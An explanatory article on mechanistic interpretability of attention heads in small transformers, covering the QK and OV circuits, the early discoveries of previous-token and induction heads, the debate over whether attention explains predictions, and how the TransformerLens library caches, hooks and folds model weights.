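# TransformerLens and the study of individual attention heads in toy models

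## What is an attention head, and why study it in a very small model?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer's behaviour depends on numerical weights that are set during training, and nobody writes down what each weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm from the trained weights, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

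An attention head is one of the parts of a transformer. Heads are the only parts that move information from one position in the text to another, so a model can use earlier words only through them. Much of the work on single heads uses TransformerLens, an open-source library by the researcher Neel Nanda for reading and changing the numbers inside a running model. Much of it also concerns "toy" models of one or two layers.

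### From text to logits

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, about 50,000. It turns "The cat sat" into three tokens, one per word, but it splits rarer words into pieces. Nanda (2022), in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, counts five tokens in "antidisestablishmentarianism". The model then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix W_E, to get a vector (a list of numbers). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use very often, the vector has 768 entries. Attention does not by itself account for word order, so GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that encodes each token's position.

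These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which has one running vector for each token position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps information unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

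A standard layer consists of an attention half, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which applies a non-linear function to each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If " on" has the highest logit at "sat", it is the model's most probable next token. The model predicts the next token at every position, so it makes three predictions for the three tokens of "The cat sat".

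A transformer with no layers computes its logits by applying W_U W_E to the current token, so at best it can learn a table of which token tends to follow which ("Barack", then "Obama"). Elhage and colleagues point out that the same term is present in every larger transformer, as the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and the attention heads add to it.

### Inside one head

At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the residual stream by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. These are short vectors; in GPT-2 small, each vector has 64 entries. To compute an attention score for how much "sat" attends to "cat", the head multiplies the query at "sat" and the key at "cat" entry by entry and adds up the products. Vaswani and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the key's length. They suspected that without this step, long vectors would produce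 scores so large that the softmax would barely respond to small changes in the weights, which would hurt training.

Two operations turn the scores into an attention pattern. The causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, because otherwise a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights for each querying position sum to one, with masked positions getting zero and the rest getting positive weights.

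The head then averages the value vectors using those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which restores the full width of 768. It adds the product to the residual stream at the querying position. Researchers use "attend", "read" and "write" as shorthand for these multiplications and additions.

A layer has several heads side by side, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues show that each head adds its own separate term to the layer's output, without access to what the other heads in the layer are computing. The original paper describes the output as one operation, in which the heads' averages are put end to end and the long vector is multiplied by one large matrix. If the matrix is cut into blocks, one per head, the product becomes a sum in which each block multiplies only its own head's average. (The same arithmetic makes the dot product of (2, 3) and (3,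 4) equal to 2 × 3 plus 3 × 4.) The two forms give the same result, but concatenation runs faster on a computer. This separation makes it reasonable to study a single head, although heads in later layers do use the outputs of earlier heads.

### One head worked by hand

In this example, the residual stream has two numbers per position and the head has dimension 1, so each query, key and value is a single number and the scaling factor is 1. W_Q is the row (1, 0), W_K is the row (0, 1), W_V is the row (1, 1), and W_O is the column (0, 1). The vectors in the second column of the table below are invented, and the example ignores position.

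| Token | Residual stream | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The query at "sat" is 1, so its scores against the three keys are 0, 2 and 1. Exponentiating gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 11.11, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The query at "cat" is 0. Both of its permitted scores are therefore 0, and its attention splits evenly. "The" has only itself to attend to. The full attention pattern is:

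| Query position | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| sat | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

At "sat" the average value is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 2, or 1.91. Multiplying by W_O gives the vector (0, 1.91), and adding that to the stream changes it from (1, 1) to (1, 2.91). If the unembedding uses the second entry as the logit for " on", that logit is 2.91, of which 1 came from the embedding of "sat" and 1.91 from the head.

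### Where a head attends and what it writes

Queries and keys affect the head's output only through their product. If x_i is the residual stream at the querying position and x_j is the residual stream at the position it attends to, the score between them is x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, so a single matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices combine in the same way. The head outputs the attention-weighted sum of W_O W_V x_j over all permitted positions j, so W_OV = W_O W_V determines what each position contributes.

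In the example, W_QK has a single non-zero entry, which multiplies the first number at the querying position by the second number at the other position. W_OV adds the two numbers at the attended position and puts the total in the second slot. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the head unchanged, so researchers give little importance to the individual numbers in a query or a key and study the products instead.

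The two products are called the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues use these names for the longer products that extend to the vocabulary, W_E^T W_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E, while Nanda's glossary calls those the "full" circuits and keeps the short names for W_QK and W_OV. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats vectors as rows, as most code does, so it writes W_Q W_K^T where others write W_Q^T W_K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each full circuit is a table of 2.5 billion entries, one for every pair of tokens.

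The softmax makes it hard to study the two circuits separately, because it makes a head's output a non-linear function of its input. Elhage and colleagues get round this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed, or "frozen". If we ignore layer normalisation, the second run of an attention-only model (one without MLPs) has no non-linear steps, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

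In the worked example, suppose we double the vector for "cat" to (0, 4). With the pattern frozen, the contribution of "cat" to the head's output at "sat" exactly doubles. If the pattern can change, the score for "cat" rises to 4 and its weight to 0.94, so its contribution rises from about 1.3 to about 3.7. Freezing the pattern isolates the OV side, but the result leaves out any effect a change would have had on where heads attend.

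The split between the QK and OV circuits also causes predictable errors. What a head copies from a position depends only on that position, not on which later token attends to it. If a single head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither can link "in" to "mind". Elhage and colleagues found these errors in one-layer models and describe them as common in the models' expanded weights.

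The QK side is the easier half to inspect because anyone can plot its attention pattern. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half, because the value is a dense vector whose entries need not match anything a person could name. An attention plot shows where a head attends, but not what the head does with the information there.

### What a toy model leaves out

In this field, a toy model is a very small transformer that researchers train in order to study how it works internally. Elhage and colleagues built toy models with zero, one or two layers, usually with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, and trained them on ordinary text. These models are as wide as GPT-2 small, but they have no MLPs and far fewer layers than GPT-2 small (12) or GPT-3 (96).

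Two further omissions, of biases and layer normalisation, mainly simplify the notation. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, can be absorbed into the weights by giving the stream an extra entry that always equals one. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads it, is linear except for its division by the standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues treat that division as a variable scaling factor and leave it out of their equations, though their trained models do contain it. The embedding, residual stream, attention and unembedding all remain in full.

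Very small models are attractive to study because their algebra can be worked out in full. The logits of a one-layer attention-only model can be written as the direct path plus one term for each head, and each term can be read as a statement about tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the resulting account of small models near-complete, and say that many layers and MLPs make the same precision much harder to reach in large ones. "Near-complete" is a fair description of the mathematics, but it is less clear whether the account amounts to understanding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) compares its grasp of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the procedure is fully understood but contains far too much for a person to hold in mind.

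A toy model can also show how few components a task needs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on a symbolic version of indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence names two people, one of them then hands something over, and the model must name the other as the recipient. After "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", the right answer is "Anna". A model with one layer and two heads, without MLPs or normalisation, reached perfect accuracy. This shows that such a model is enough when trained only on this task, but a model trained on general text may well do it differently.

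Attention-only models leave out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, not counting the embeddings. In a layer of width d, the query, key, value and output matrices of all the heads together hold 4d² weights. The MLP usually expands the vector to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes 8d² weights. Elhage and colleagues give the same two-thirds figure, but think the omission is more serious than that fraction suggests, because many heads in a full model interact with MLPs and cannot be explained without them. They say they left MLPs out partly because they had made far less progress on them. Attention-only models also predict text rather poorly, and nobody uses them outside research.

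Researchers study attention heads in toy models because they hope to find the same kinds of heads in larger ones. Three kinds matter most. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token, attends to the token that followed it and predicts that token again, so after "The cat sat down. The cat" it raises the logit of " sat". Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 1.8 is the ninth head in the second layer. In the two-layer models, an induction head is never in layer 0 because it depends on a previous-token head in the layer before it.

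## Who first found previous-token and induction heads?

By 2019, two research groups had described heads that attend to the previous token, one in translation models and the other in Google's language model BERT. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in December 2021 and credit the discovery to their co-author Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. Both discoveries predate TransformerLens, which Nanda, another co-author, released in 2022 after leaving Anthropic.

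### Previous-token heads in BERT and in translation models

The study of attention patterns probably began with visualisations by Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper. Two years later, researchers were classifying dozens of heads.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads in a 12-layer version of BERT. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so it has no causal mask and its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. The researchers ran it on 1,000 random stretches of Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long, and measured the average share of attention each head gave to the current, previous and next token. Four heads gave more than half to the previous token, and five did so to the next.

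Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. They looked mainly at the encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence, which has 48 heads in six layers. They called a head "positional" if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice was always the previous or the next token.

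These two criteria can disagree. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest thinly would fail the first criterion but pass the second. A head that gives 90% to the previous token at six positions out of ten, and nothing at the others, averages 54%, so it would pass the first but fail the second. The difference hardly mattered in the translation models, where the largest attention weight of every positional head averaged more than 80%.

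Voita and colleagues also tested which heads the translations depended on. They added an adjustable gate to each head's output, then continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 points. The positional heads and those that tracked grammatical relations were among the last removed. However, the encoder's weights kept changing as the gates closed, and some positional heads began to track grammar as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which functions the model needs than of what each head originally did.

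A head that attends by position can also seem to track grammar. Clark and colleagues measured how often a head's most-attended word was the grammatically related one, and compared the result with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the rule 70.2%, so the head may have been doing little more than attending to the neighbouring word. For direct objects and their verbs, the best head scored 86.8% and the rule 40.0%, so a fixed distance cannot explain the head's score.

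Neither study's tests would have picked out an induction head, because they were designed to find heads that attend at a fixed distance or follow a grammatical relation. How far back an induction head attends depends on where the current token last appeared, so it may be seven tokens in one sentence and ninety in the next.

### Does an attention pattern explain a prediction?

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in BERT's middle layers went to a marker that separates one text from the next. Changing how much attention the marker received had little effect on BERT's output. They suggested that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply. If so, a token can receive a large attention weight without mattering much to the prediction. Researchers were already disputing whether attention weights show which tokens matter.

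Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Their networks processed the text in both directions and had a single attention step on top. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

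For the first test, they ranked the words by how sensitive the output was to each one (its gradient) and by how much the output changed when they deleted it. They then compared these rankings with the attention weights, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement with the gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step, agreement on the film reviews was about 0.65. Their explanation is that a recurrent network has already mixed information from the whole text into each position, so the weight at "waste" also reflects other words.

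For the second test, they replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. In one negative film review, the trained network attended heavily to "waste", but the researchers found weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same output. One exception was a network that identified diabetic patients from hospital records. Its predictions seemed to depend on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

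Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search allowed too much freedom. A trained component computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from it and searched for new ones separately for each text. The average film review has 179 tokens, and the network reduces them to one number, so many different weightings unsurprisingly give the same answer. Some of the tasks also barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

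Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, but for a similar change in output, the attention in these networks differed less from the original than it had with Jain and Wallace's method. They then fed each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently held some information about which words matter that the alternatives lacked. On the anaemia records, however, the original and alternative weights worked equally well.

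Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of why the model gave its answer, and if two incompatible patterns lead to the same answer, neither can be that account. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a pattern can be one reasonable explanation among several, but conceded that their own results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful one. Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluding that attention "noisily predicts" what is important to a model but is not a reliable guide. Reverse engineering needs a faithful account, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's concession matters more for it than their rebuttal.

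These experiments don't show what happens in a transformer, where many heads work across several layers. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave a more specific answer for attention-only models. When a head acts on its own, its attention pattern can be interpreted directly, and its OV circuit gives its effect on the logits. The pattern is misleading when heads compose, that is, when a later head uses an earlier head's output.

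After "The cat sat down. The cat", an induction head's attention pattern correctly shows the head attending to "sat". It doesn't show that the head attends there only because a previous-token head has already added information about "cat" at that position. The previous-token head's own pattern doesn't show this either, only that the head attends one token back.

Gradients can also miss the first "cat"'s effect on where an induction head attends. When the head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes to the scores barely change the weights, so the gradient attributes little of the head's attention to that word. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so their gradients ignored any effect a word had on where the model attended. Their deletion test avoids this problem, and its results also agreed poorly with attention.

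### Garcon and PySvelte

Anthropic's team did nearly all its interpretability work through an internal library called Garcon. On a small model, a researcher can read intermediate values in a notebook by attaching hooks, pieces of code that run at a chosen point in the model. This becomes difficult when a model is so large that its values are spread over several machines.

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the library gets round this. The library runs the model on a server and lists named "probe points" to which the researcher can send a short function. The function either saves the value at that point or replaces it with another for the model to use from there on. Setting a neuron to zero takes a few lines of code. A function can also keep a running record on the server, such as the ten inputs, out of millions, that activate a neuron most strongly, so the server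 doesn't have to send back every intermediate value. The toy models were small enough not to need any of this, but the team valued having the same interface for models of every size.

The team looked at attention patterns with a second tool, PySvelte, which Olah created to connect Python code to interactive graphics in a web browser. Anthropic released PySvelte publicly as an unsupported example. Anthropic's *PySvelte* page became a read-only archive on 23 December 2021, the day after the paper came out. Garcon had only about 1,000 lines of code, but they relied heavily on Anthropic's own model code and computing systems, so the team published a description of Garcon instead of the code.

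### The zero-layer model

Elhage and colleagues started with a transformer with no layers. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is a vector with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. It can learn at most bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another. If "Obama" follows "Barack" 80% of the time in the training text, the ideal logit for "Obama" is the logarithm of 0.8, plus any constant shared by every possible next token, since the softmax cancels it.

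The model can only approximate these statistics. A table covering every pair of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries, but with vectors of 768 numbers, W_U and W_E have only about 77 million between them.

In larger models, W_U W_E covers only part of the bigram table, because other components also predict some of it. It often supplies pairs that general grammatical rules miss, such as first names and surnames. The name "unembedding" is slightly misleading, because if W_U simply undid W_E, the model would predict the current token again.

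### One layer: path expansion and skip-trigrams

In a model with one layer of attention, let A^h_ij be the weight with which head h at position i attends to position j. Leaving out position vectors and layer normalisation, the logits at position i are:

W_U (W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j)

The bracket holds the residual stream after the attention layer. Multiplying it out gives:

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

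This is the same step as turning a(b + c) into ab + ac. Elhage and colleagues call it path expansion because each term corresponds to a single route from the input tokens to the logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head.

Each head's term involves three tokens. The head attends from the current token B to an earlier token A, and this changes the logit of a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call the combination a skip-trigram and write it "A… BC", since any number of tokens can stand between A and B. The full QK circuit has an entry for every pair of A and B, and the full OV circuit has one for every pair of A and C. Searching both tables for large entries turned up skip-trigrams such as these:

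| Earlier token (A) | Current token (B) | Likelier next token (C) | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | in | mind | A common phrase |
| Israel | K | nes | The Knesset, Israel's parliament |
| lambda | `$\` | lambda | LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics |
| nbsp | `>&` | nbsp | The HTML code for a non-breaking space |
| Ralph, after a space | R | alph | A name that the tokenizer splits when no space precedes it |

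The last three rows are forms of copying, in which a head makes a token that has already appeared more likely to appear again. Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for this. A test based on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit classified 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads. A few heads depended mainly on position instead, including one that attended to either the current or the previous token.

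One-layer models copy more crudely than induction heads do. The QK circuit allows a token to be copied if it would plausibly follow the current one, based on statistics fixed in training. If "cat" and "sat" rarely occur together in the training text, the model cannot use the fact that "sat" followed "cat" earlier in the context.

The "keep… in bay" error can also be described mathematically. Elhage and colleagues compare a head to a function of three tokens that must have the form f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c). Here f₁ is how strongly b attends to a, and f₂ is how much a raises the logit of c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in" and 0.3 when it is "at", and that at full attention "keep" adds 5 to the logit of "mind" and 4 to that of "bay". After "in", the head adds 3.0 to "mind" and 2.4 to "bay". After "at", it adds 1.5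 and 1.2. Changing the attention weight scales both boosts by the same factor, so "mind" always gets the larger one, even after "keep… at", where "bay" is right.

The direct path can reduce these errors by making "bay" less likely right after "in", or a second head can handle "at" separately. Elhage and colleagues think accepting such errors is probably worthwhile for a model with few heads, though they did not measure how much the errors reduce prediction accuracy.

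A list of skip-trigrams does not fully describe a one-layer model, because the softmax makes each earlier token's share of attention depend on the other tokens' scores. Suppose "in" has a score of 2 for "keep" and 0 for the only other token it can attend to. "Keep" then gets 88% of the attention. Add a third token with a score of 5, and the share of "keep" drops to about 5%. The entries for "keep… in mind" are unchanged in both tables, but the skip-trigram now has almost no effect. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote, but anyone who treats the largest entries as a summary of the model's behaviour can easily miss it. They also warn that QK scores are not comparable between different current tokens, and that a head may have no weight for a useful pattern because another head already handles it.

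### Induction heads, and a library for outsiders

The team found induction heads in its two-layer models. Olah and Nanda analysed the toy models Nelson Elhage had made, drawing on earlier experiments by Elhage and Catherine Olsson. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Olah discovered induction heads and Nanda improved the team's understanding of how heads compose, but contributions to the wider framework are impossible to separate completely.

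The team presented its work as a continuation of earlier studies of attention heads and did not claim to have discovered previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues cite both Clark and Voita in the follow-up paper. The team's contribution was to explain what previous-token heads are for, by finding that induction heads depend on them.

In December 2021, people outside Anthropic could read the paper, watch videos and work through exercises, all listed on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* page. To repeat the experiments, they had to write their own code for reading and changing a model's intermediate values. Such work was possible, as Clark and colleagues had shown by extracting BERT's attention patterns in 2019, but each new model design took extra work.

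Nanda ran into the same difficulty when he left Anthropic to do independent research. He recalls in *Transformer Lens*, the documentation for the library he then wrote, that he was frustrated to find good open-source software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. He released the library in 2022 as EasyTransformer, later renamed it TransformerLens, and based its core features on Garcon's interface. Outsiders could then open a small public model in an online notebook and use ready-made hooks to read or replace the values inside a single head.

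## What does TransformerLens do to a model?

TransformerLens lets users read and edit every intermediate value in a model, and it stores each head's weights separately. By default, it also rewrites the weights in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. A short session with `attn-only-2l` uses most of these features. Nanda trained this toy model for the library, and it has two layers of attention heads and no MLPs.

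### A session on a two-layer model

The code below takes out one head and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting a sentence.

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("attn-only-2l")
tokens = model.to_tokens("The cat sat down. The cat sat")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
patterns = cache["blocks.1.attn.hook_pattern"]

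def remove_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0.0
    return z

before = model(tokens, return_type="loss")
after = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.1.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
print(before.item(), after.item())
```

`from_pretrained` downloads the weights and builds the model as a `HookedTransformer`, the library's original model class. `to_tokens` turns the sentence into token numbers and puts a beginning-of-sequence marker in front. If every word and the full stop are single tokens, the input has nine positions, numbered 0 to 8.

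`run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns the logits and a cache of the intermediate values. The next line gets the attention patterns of layer 1 from the cache as an array with four axes: text, head, query position and key position. `patterns[0, 3]` is the nine-by-nine table for head 1.3, and `patterns[0, 3, 7, 3]` is the weight with which the second "cat" attends to the first "sat", which would be high in an induction head.

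The hook function `remove_head` receives the array z, which holds each head's weighted average of value vectors before multiplication by W_O. It sets the values for head 1.3 (an arbitrary choice) to zero at every position and returns the array to the model.

The last lines compare the model's loss with and without the head. The loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and `return_type="loss"` returns the average over positions. `run_with_hooks` attaches the hook for a single run and then detaches it. `after` minus `before` is how much removing the head increases the loss on this sentence.

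Nanda runs the same kind of test on GPT-2 small in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, using a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper. Removing head 0.8 raised the loss from 3.999 to 5.453. (The notebook's text mentions head 0.7, but its code removes 0.8.) The typical probability the model gave the right token fell from about 1 in 55 to 1 in 233, a large effect for one head out of 144. The test doesn't show what the head does, and some of the increase in loss may come from giving later layers a zero they never received in training.

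Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to do usually attends to the marker at the front, much as BERT's heads attend to the separator. Without the marker, it attends to the first real word instead. One of Nanda's test sentences starts with "Claire", says that she and Mary went shopping, and stops just before naming the person Mary gives some milk to. GPT-2 small's logit for the right answer, " Claire", is 6.75 higher than its logit for " Mary" with the marker, but only 2.78 higher without it. Nanda trained the toy models with the marker and warns that they will probably break without it. The marker also shifts every word by one position, a common cause of off-by-one errors.

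### Hook points and the activation cache

A hook point is a function that returns its input unchanged. TransformerLens places one at each intermediate value in the model's code, where it has no effect until a researcher attaches another function to it. The attached function receives the current value and the hook point. If it returns a new value, the model continues with that one. If it returns nothing and doesn't modify the current value, the model continues as before.

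Nanda's notebook illustrates this with a network that only does arithmetic. It squares its input, adds 3, squares the result and subtracts 4, so an input of 5 becomes 25, 28, 784 and finally 780. A hook that replaces the second square with zero leaves the earlier values unchanged but changes the output to −4, because everything after the hook point uses the new value.

PyTorch, the software in which most of these models run, has hooks of its own, but they attach to whole layers. Hook points attach to individual values, including those inside a layer, an idea that Nanda took from Garcon's probe points. The names follow a pattern, with `blocks.0` for layer 0 and `attn` for its attention half. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small and a ten-token input:

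| Hook point | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | Residual stream entering the layer | 1 × 10 × 768 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | Queries, keys and values | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores` | Attention scores, before the softmax | 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | Attention patterns, after the softmax | 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 |
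| `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` | Each head's weighted average of values | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | Output of the attention half, all heads added up | 1 × 10 × 768 |

The leading 1 is the number of texts, and the 12 is the number of heads. The last row has no axis for heads because the model has already summed their outputs. A researcher can recover one head's output by multiplying its slice of z by that head's W_O.

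The cache is a dictionary that maps these names to the values from one run. Storing everything is convenient for short inputs, but it takes a lot of memory for long ones because the size of an attention pattern grows with the square of the text's length. At GPT-2 small's limit of 1,024 tokens, the patterns of its 144 heads contain about 151 million numbers, or 600 megabytes at four bytes each, and the scores take up the same amount. `run_with_cache` therefore accepts a `names_filter`, which restricts what it stores, and a `stop_at_layer`, which ends the run early. As in Garcon, a hook can also keep only a running total over thousands of texts.

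A well-known problem with hooks is that they stay on the model until they are cleared. This is easy to miss because `run_with_hooks` clears them when it finishes. But if a faulty hook raises an error halfway through, the clearing may never happen, and the next experiment runs on an altered model without any warning. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` removes the leftover hooks.

Most experiments on heads combine the cache with a hook. In activation patching, for example, the hook inserts a value cached from a run on a different input. Nanda's notebook displays attention patterns with CircuitsVis, a plotting library by Alan Cooney that builds on Anthropic's PySvelte.

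### The weights of a single head

The original GPT-2 code packs the query, key and value weights of all the heads in a layer into one large matrix. TransformerLens separates them. In GPT-2 small, W_Q, W_K and W_V for a layer each have size 12 × 768 × 64, and W_O has size 12 × 64 × 768, where the first axis indexes the heads. Because the code treats vectors as rows, the OV circuit is W_V W_O, and `model.W_V[1, 3] @ model.W_O[1, 3]` computes it for head 1.3.

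Writing these products out in full wastes memory. The OV circuit of a GPT-2 small head is a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two factors with 98,304 entries in total. The vocabulary-sized version would take up 10 gigabytes for a single head, while its factors have 6.4 million entries and take up 26 megabytes.

The `FactoredMatrix` class stores the two factors separately. For a product AB, where A is tall and thin and B is short and wide, it can find norms, singular values and eigenvalues without building AB. For example, any non-zero eigenvalue λ of AB is also an eigenvalue of BA, which is only 64 × 64. This follows from multiplying both sides of ABv = λv by B, which gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv). If A is the column (1, 2) and B is the row (3, 4), AB is a 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues 11 and 0, while BA is the single number 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

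`FactoredMatrix` leaves out the zero eigenvalues, so each GPT-2 small head has 64 to inspect instead of 50,257. `model.OV` and `model.QK` return the products for every head at once. Using these, the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used to find copying heads takes a few seconds for all 144 heads, even on the vocabulary-sized tables.

### Folding and centring the weights

Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations. TransformerLens moves most of it into the neighbouring weights, so that the equations more closely describe the model as it runs.

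Layer normalisation works on the residual stream at one position at a time. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. If n is the stream after the subtraction and division, a head computes its query as

(γ ⊙ n + β) W_Q + b_Q = n (diag(γ) W_Q) + (β W_Q + b_Q)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and b_Q is the query bias. TransformerLens stores the two brackets on the right as the new W_Q and b_Q, a step known as folding. With single numbers, take n = 0.5, γ = 4, β = 1, a weight of 3 and a bias of 2. The original calculation gives (4 × 0.5 + 1) × 3 + 2 = 11. The folded weight is 12 and the folded bias is 5, and 0.5 × 12 + 5 is also 11.

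Everything that reads from the stream subtracts the mean first, so adding the same amount to every entry of the stream never affects the model's output. This allows a second simplification: TransformerLens centres the weights that write to the stream, so each output has a mean of zero. A head that used to write (5, 1, 0) now writes (3, −1, −2). Without centring, two heads could appear to write different things and still have the same effect.

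The same reasoning applies to the unembedding. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and −2. When TransformerLens centres W_U, the logits can therefore change but the probabilities do not. A head's contribution to the logit of " sat" then measures how much the head raises that logit relative to the average over all tokens.

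Finally, TransformerLens moves the value bias b_V into the layer's output bias. The attention weights in a row sum to one, so averaging the values leaves b_V intact, and it adds the same constant, b_V W_O, to the residual stream wherever the head attends. Once that constant is in the output bias, z depends entirely on the tokens the head attends to.

All four changes preserve the model's predictions, apart from rounding. The division by σ has to stay, because it isn't linear and σ depends on everything earlier components wrote at that position. A calculation of exactly how much a head added to a logit therefore applies only to the run that supplied σ. The library provides a hook point, `hook_scale`, for reading σ or holding it fixed.

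Folding makes heads easier to read because their weight matrices then include the learned scaling. In the example above, anyone who looked only at the original weight of 3 would miss that the model first multiplies its input by 4.

Folding the final β into the unembedding also gives GPT-2 an explicit bias on its logits, which its published weights lack. This bias is higher for more common tokens. The TransformerLens notebook lists 6.98 for " the" and −3.83 for " RandomRedditor". The bias for " John" is 1.3 higher than for " Mary", which makes " John" 3.7 times as likely, all else being equal. Nanda estimates this is about a third of the effect of the whole circuit GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. A researcher who always made " John" the right answer would mistakenly credit the heads with some of that advantage.

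### The supplied toy models

Nanda trained 12 toy models for the library, in three families of four:

| Layers | Attention only | With MLPs, GELU | With MLPs, SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `attn-only-1l` | `gelu-1l` | `solu-1l` |
| 2 | `attn-only-2l` | `gelu-2l` | `solu-2l` |
| 3 | `attn-only-3l` | `gelu-3l` | `solu-3l` |
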